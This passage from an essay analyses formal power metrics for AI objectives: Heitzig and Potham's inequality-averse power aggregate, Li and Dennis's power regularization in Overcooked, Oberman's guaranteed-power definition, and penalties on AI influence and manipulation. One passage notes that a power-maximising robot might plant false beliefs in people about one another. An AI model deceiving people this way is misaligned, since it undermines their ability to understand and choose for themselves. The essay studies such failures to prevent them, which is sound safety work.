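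The axioms again leave little freedom in choosing P. P may depend only on the individual scores, must not depend on who has which score, and must rise whenever anyone's score rises. The comparison between two states must not depend on people whose scores are the same in both. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged, so a person's term must approach zero as their power grows without limit. As before, scaling every capability by the same factor must not change the ranking.

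One further requirement, about fairness, is then enough to determine the exponential terms, and Heitzig and Potham offer two that would work. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P, as long as the stronger person doesn't end up weaker than the other. The second is that some losses to one person must be too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up for. The outer logarithm comes from requiring that a lone person's power add up across unrelated situations.

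A corollary is that if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 always lowers P, even if k others who had 1 bit each gain unlimited power. For example, when ξ = 1 and k = 1, the two people's terms add up to 1 before the change. Afterwards, the person reduced to 0 bits contributes 1 alone and the other's term is still above zero, so the total rises and P falls.

At ξ = 1, this protection can fail if just two other people gain enough. Three people with 1 bit each contribute 1.5 in total. If one falls to 0 and the other two rise above 2 bits each, the total drops below 1.5 and P rises. Protecting one person's last binary choice against gains by a million others would require a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

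When a person has more than that last choice, a loss of options is much easier to offset with gains for someone else. A footnote in the 2025 paper gives the rates at ξ = 1 for people with many options. Taking one option from a person with k options can be offset by giving two more to someone else who has k, or five more to someone who has 2k.

The robot scores actions by combining P over future steps and uncertain outcomes, with extra weight on bad outcomes. It chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but deliberately doesn't always choose the best, because the measure probably misses some aspects of power, which full maximisation could drive to bad extremes.

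The test of the 2025 version used a small grid where a locked door separated a person from a goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way. Because there was only one person in the grid, the test couldn't show how the objective divides power between people.

### Ana's and Ben's scores

For the lamp and the box, let ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, and ignore discounting. The goals are the four end states, such as "lamp on, box left". Under independence, Ana can set the lamp but has an even chance of finding the box where she wants it, so her capability is 0.5 for each goal. Ben controls the box and has an even chance with the lamp, so his capability is also 0.5 for each goal. Both have 0 bits.

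Suppose that under obedience Ben follows nine out of ten commands regardless of what he wants. Ana's capability rises to 0.9, and Ben's falls to 0.25 because both the lamp and the box now depend on what Ana wants. Under override, Ana's capability is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.275. The last column of the table uses only goals about each person's own object, which is the lamp for Ana and the box for Ben.

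| Case | Ana's power | Ben's power | P | P, own objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Obedience | 1.696 | −2 | −2.107 | −1.322 |
| Override | 1.852 | −1.725 | −1.841 | −1.106 |

P is highest under independence for both sets of goals, so a robot with this objective would have a reason to end Ana's control in either form. None of the plain sums considered so far gave that result.

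The new measure of power and the new way of adding it up both contribute. The individual powers in the table add up to 0 for independence, −0.304 for obedience and 0.127 for override. The new measure alone therefore rules out obedience, because it no longer counts choices Ben wouldn't make. But override would still have the highest plain sum, and only the aversion to inequality rules it out.

### When Ben obeys because he wants to

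The judgement about obedience depends on what the behaviour model predicts Ben would do if he wanted something else. If an observer has seen the box end up where Ana said on nine days out of ten, at least three explanations fit that record.

| Explanation of Ben's behaviour | Chance that he gets the side he wants | P | P, own objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| He follows nine commands in ten, whatever he wants | 0.5 | −2.107 | −1.322 |
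| He obeys out of habit eight times in ten and otherwise does what he wants | 0.6 | −1.626 | −0.918 |
| He always does what he wants, which is usually what Ana says | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If Ben obeys only because he wants the same thing, he and Ana each have the same power as when they were independent. Ana can't count on his help, because the calculation averages his behaviour over all the goals he might have had. This seems right for a friend who likes to help, since he doesn't need protection.

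It is less reassuring if Ana has persuaded Ben to want whatever she wants. The robot doesn't use people's actual goals, which Heitzig and Potham regard as changeable and impossible to identify with certainty. A change in Ben's goals therefore doesn't change P, provided he would still act differently if he wanted something different. The robot has no incentive to cause or prevent such a change.

The second explanation also reverses the ranking of the two forms of control. Obedience out of habit scores −1.626, better than override at −1.841, while obedience regardless of Ben's wishes scores worse than override. The 2025 paper describes people as roughly this kind of mixture, in which a person with some probability follows habits that reflect social norms and otherwise pursues a goal imperfectly. So whether the robot prefers Ana to command Ben or bypass him depends on how much of his deference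 the modeller attributes to habit.

#### Threats and wages

The goal-based measure, unlike the information measures, can distinguish a wage from an effective threat if the list of goals includes money as well as the box. Suppose Ana is equally likely to give either order, and Ben's goals specify both which side the box is on and whether money changes hands.

| Arrangement | Ben's power, bits |
|---|---|
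| Ana can neither pay nor fine him | 1 |
| She offers him pay for obeying, which he may turn down | 1.322 |
| She fines him for disobeying | 0 |

The offer adds to his options because he can still put the box on either side unpaid, and half the time he can also be paid for putting it on a given side. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The fine makes his existing options unreliable because he can put the box on a given side without paying only when Ana happens to order that side, so no combination has a probability above 0.5.

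If the goals covered only the box, the threat of a fine would make no difference, because a simulated Ben who wanted the box on the left would put it there and ignore the fine. The complete list of goals is also odd, because it gives "left and fined" the same weight as "left and not fined".

### Where power over others still raises the score

P rises with each person's power, whatever its source. Ana's 1.696 bits under obedience include everything she can get done through Ben, and P falls only because his loss weighs more than her gain. His loss weighs less if he has more power to begin with. In the next table, Ben also has some lamps that he alone controls and that Ana has no goals about. Each lamp adds 1 bit to his power. Under obedience, he again follows nine commands in ten, regardless of what he wants.

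| Ben's extra lamps | Independence | Obedience | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2.107 | −1.841 |
| 1 | −0.585 | −1.207 | −0.949 |
| 2 | −0.322 | −0.388 | −0.142 |
| 3 | −0.170 | 0.306 | 0.535 |

With two extra lamps, the robot would have a reason to let Ana override Ben. With three, it would prefer either form of control to leaving him free. The objective protects people from control by anyone about as strong as they are or stronger, but it can favour giving a weak person control over a strong one, even if the strong person has done nothing to the weak one. Limiting the goals to each person's own object removes this effect, because Ana then gains nothing from moving Ben's box.

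Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, without a formal analysis, that the robot would be cautious about giving people the means to harm themselves, and even less likely to give them the means to harm others because of its aversion to inequality. The earlier lock example provides a simple test. Ana has her lamp and Ben has his box, which starts on the left. The robot can give Ana a key that locks the box in place, and the lock counts as one of Ana's own things.

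The key raises Ana's power from 1 bit to 2. Ben can still keep the box on the left, but he can move it to the right only if Ana leaves it unlocked, which she does in half of her possible plans. His power drops from 1 bit to 0.32, and P falls from 0 to −0.07, so the robot would tend slightly to keep the key from her, as predicted. But if Ben also has one lamp of his own, P rises from 0.415 to 0.621 when Ana gets the key, and the robot tends to hand it over. So the prediction depends on how much power the potential victim has.

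Money raises the same problem. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to divide a resource equally between two people if each person's power grows in proportion to their share. Both papers add in a footnote that this could describe money used to pay others to make choices in one's favour. The example includes only the two people who receive the money, so it can't show whether the people they pay gain or lose.

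The robot itself might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, since this could raise P when accurate expectations would lead people to a bad joint outcome. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot's own model predicts. They say they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's capabilities and power, and recommend studying it with a combination of game theory and experiments that allow for limited rationality.

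### Penalising what another agent could take away

A more direct approach is to put power over an agent into the formula and subtract it. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of agent j over agent i as the reward that i would lose if j acted as harmfully as possible for one step:

power = (i's expected reward if everyone acts as usual) − (i's expected reward if j makes its worst move now)

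Both terms include later rewards, calculated as if everyone acted as usual after that step. Agent i then maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. With more than two agents, the penalty is the average over the others.

In a simple game from the paper, two players earn 3 each if both take a risky action, but either could reduce the other to 0 by attacking. A defensive action guarantees 2. With a penalty weighted by λ, the risky action is worth 3 − 3λ, so the defensive action is better when λ is above 1/3.

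The penalty has to apply in every state, including those that arise only after someone has misbehaved. If it applied only at the start, an agent whose partner had just failed would stop guarding against that partner, because its calculation allowed for only one failure, which had already happened.

Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium, a stable combination of policies, always exists under penalties of this kind. Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee one, because it doesn't cover payoffs that depend on the players' strategies in this way. Li and Dennis convert the penalty into an ordinary game in which, with a probability set by λ, an adversary takes over one of the agent's partners for a single step.

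#### Two ways of training

The first training method, sample-based power regularization (SBPR), follows the proof directly. At each training step, it replaces the partner's usual action with a hostile one with probability λ, and the agent learns from the result. The second method, power regularization via intrinsic motivation (PRIM), calculates at every step the damage the worst action would have caused and subtracts λ times that amount from the reward. PRIM gives a steadier signal when λ is small, but it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state to test a different action.

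Li and Dennis tested both in a version of Overcooked where one cook handles onions and the other tomatoes. Each cook has a distant private pot, and they share a nearer one, where a single wrong ingredient spoils the soup. The cooks make the most soups, nine, when one of them uses the shared pot, but that cook is then exposed to the other's mistakes. If both use their private pots, they make eight. The table gives averages over five runs with λ = 0.25.

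| Method | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

Both methods reduced the reward by about a tenth and power by well over a third. In a second version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000, and λ was 0.0001. PRIM reduced power from six figures to about 135 for each cook, with a task reward of 94.2. SBPR kept the full task reward but left the agents exposed to the explosion, because hostile actions were too rare in training.

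Li and Dennis ran these larger tests only on teams with a shared reward and considered only one-step deviations. Each agent also learns to reduce the power others have over it, not its power over them. If Ana and Ben had separate rewards, the penalty would train Ben to keep away from Ana but give her no reason to leave him alone. To restrain an assistant that serves Ana, a designer would have to include Ben's exposure in the assistant's objective.

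#### The kind ruler and the tyrant

This definition compares the worst that Ana could do with what she usually does. Suppose that Ben earns 1 point when the box ends up on the side he wants, and that under override he always puts it there. Ana's power over him is 0 under independence. In the other two cases, it depends on how she uses her commands.

| Ana's usual command | Power, obedience | Power, override |
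|---|---|---|
| Always the side Ben wants | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Either side at random | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Always the side he doesn't want | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, a tyrant who already treats Ben as badly as possible has no power over him, because she couldn't make things worse, while the kindest ruler has the most. The measure would therefore miss the worst case if it were used as a test for domination. It is reasonable for Li and Dennis's purpose, which is to find where a failure would hurt a well-functioning team. They make no claim about how power should be defined.

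Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids this by defining a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the other party says, so the other party's present conduct doesn't affect it. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that freedom means not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will, whether or not they exercise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about domination, that a man who rejects patriarchy may still hold unjust power over women because of what he is in a position to do. For the box, Oberman's definition gives Ben a guaranteed success rate of 1 under independence and 0.1 under obedience or override, however kind Ana is.

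### Warnings, lessons and agreed authority

The bluntest remedy would be to penalise all influence on other people by reversing the sign of the influence reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention heavy penalties on influence as a possible way to remove a system's incentive to manipulate people. Ana would be penalised when Ben obeys her but not when she overrides him, so the penalty would encourage her to move the box herself.

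The penalty would also discourage useful speech, such as Ana's warning that one side of the room is wet. Suppose Ben wants the dry side, can't tell which it is, and always follows her advice, though she is wrong one time in ten. Her words fully determine his choice, so the penalty is 1 bit. A teacher would incur a larger penalty, because a successful lesson changes what the pupil does for years.

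A goal-based measure gives a different result for the warning. Ben's possible goals are to put the box on the dry side or on the wet side. Without Ana's help, he succeeds half the time, and his power P is −1 bit. With her help, he succeeds nine times in ten whichever goal he has, and P is 0.696 bits. Her information raises his power because he can use it for his own goals, while an order that he follows regardless of his goals lowers it. Two statements that change his behaviour by the same number of bits can therefore have opposite effects on P.

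Zero influence is also an unrealistic target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems trained and deployed with people will affect their preferences, even if nobody intends it, and that the harder task is to avoid undesired influence as a side effect. Penalising any departure from how a person was at the start doesn't solve this because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people change anyway, and many changes are good, such as learning something from the news. Oberman similarly concedes that a fixed cap on how far people follow an AI adviser would limit helpful influence as well as harmful influence.

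Agreed authority is harder to accommodate because the people involved want one person to have control. A crew moving a piano chooses one person to call the steps, and the basketball players in Bales's example accept their coach's decisions. Power regularisation would penalise both arrangements. Suppose an operation would raise a patient's expected reward from 5 to 10, but a malicious surgeon could reduce it to 0. The surgeon's power is 10, so with λ above 0.5 the patient would refuse the operation, however trustworthy the surgeon was.

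None of these formulas includes consent, though some of its effects can change the score. If Ben has agreed to follow Ana but would stop as soon as he wanted something else, a correct behaviour model gives him full capability for every goal, and P doesn't fall. If he has bound himself and can't withdraw, his score drops exactly as it would if she had forced him. How he came to be under her control doesn't affect the score, so a soldier who enlisted and one who was conscripted get the same score when both have to obey.

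Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as one mark of manipulation because people can't consent to influence they don't know about. A designer could therefore narrow a penalty to influence that the person doesn't know about or hasn't accepted. This would exempt the coach, the surgeon and an honest warning. It would also exempt an open threat, which works only if the victim knows about it, unless the designer can tell acceptance from submission. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people may be mistaken about how a system influences them, and asking them about it can shape their answers.
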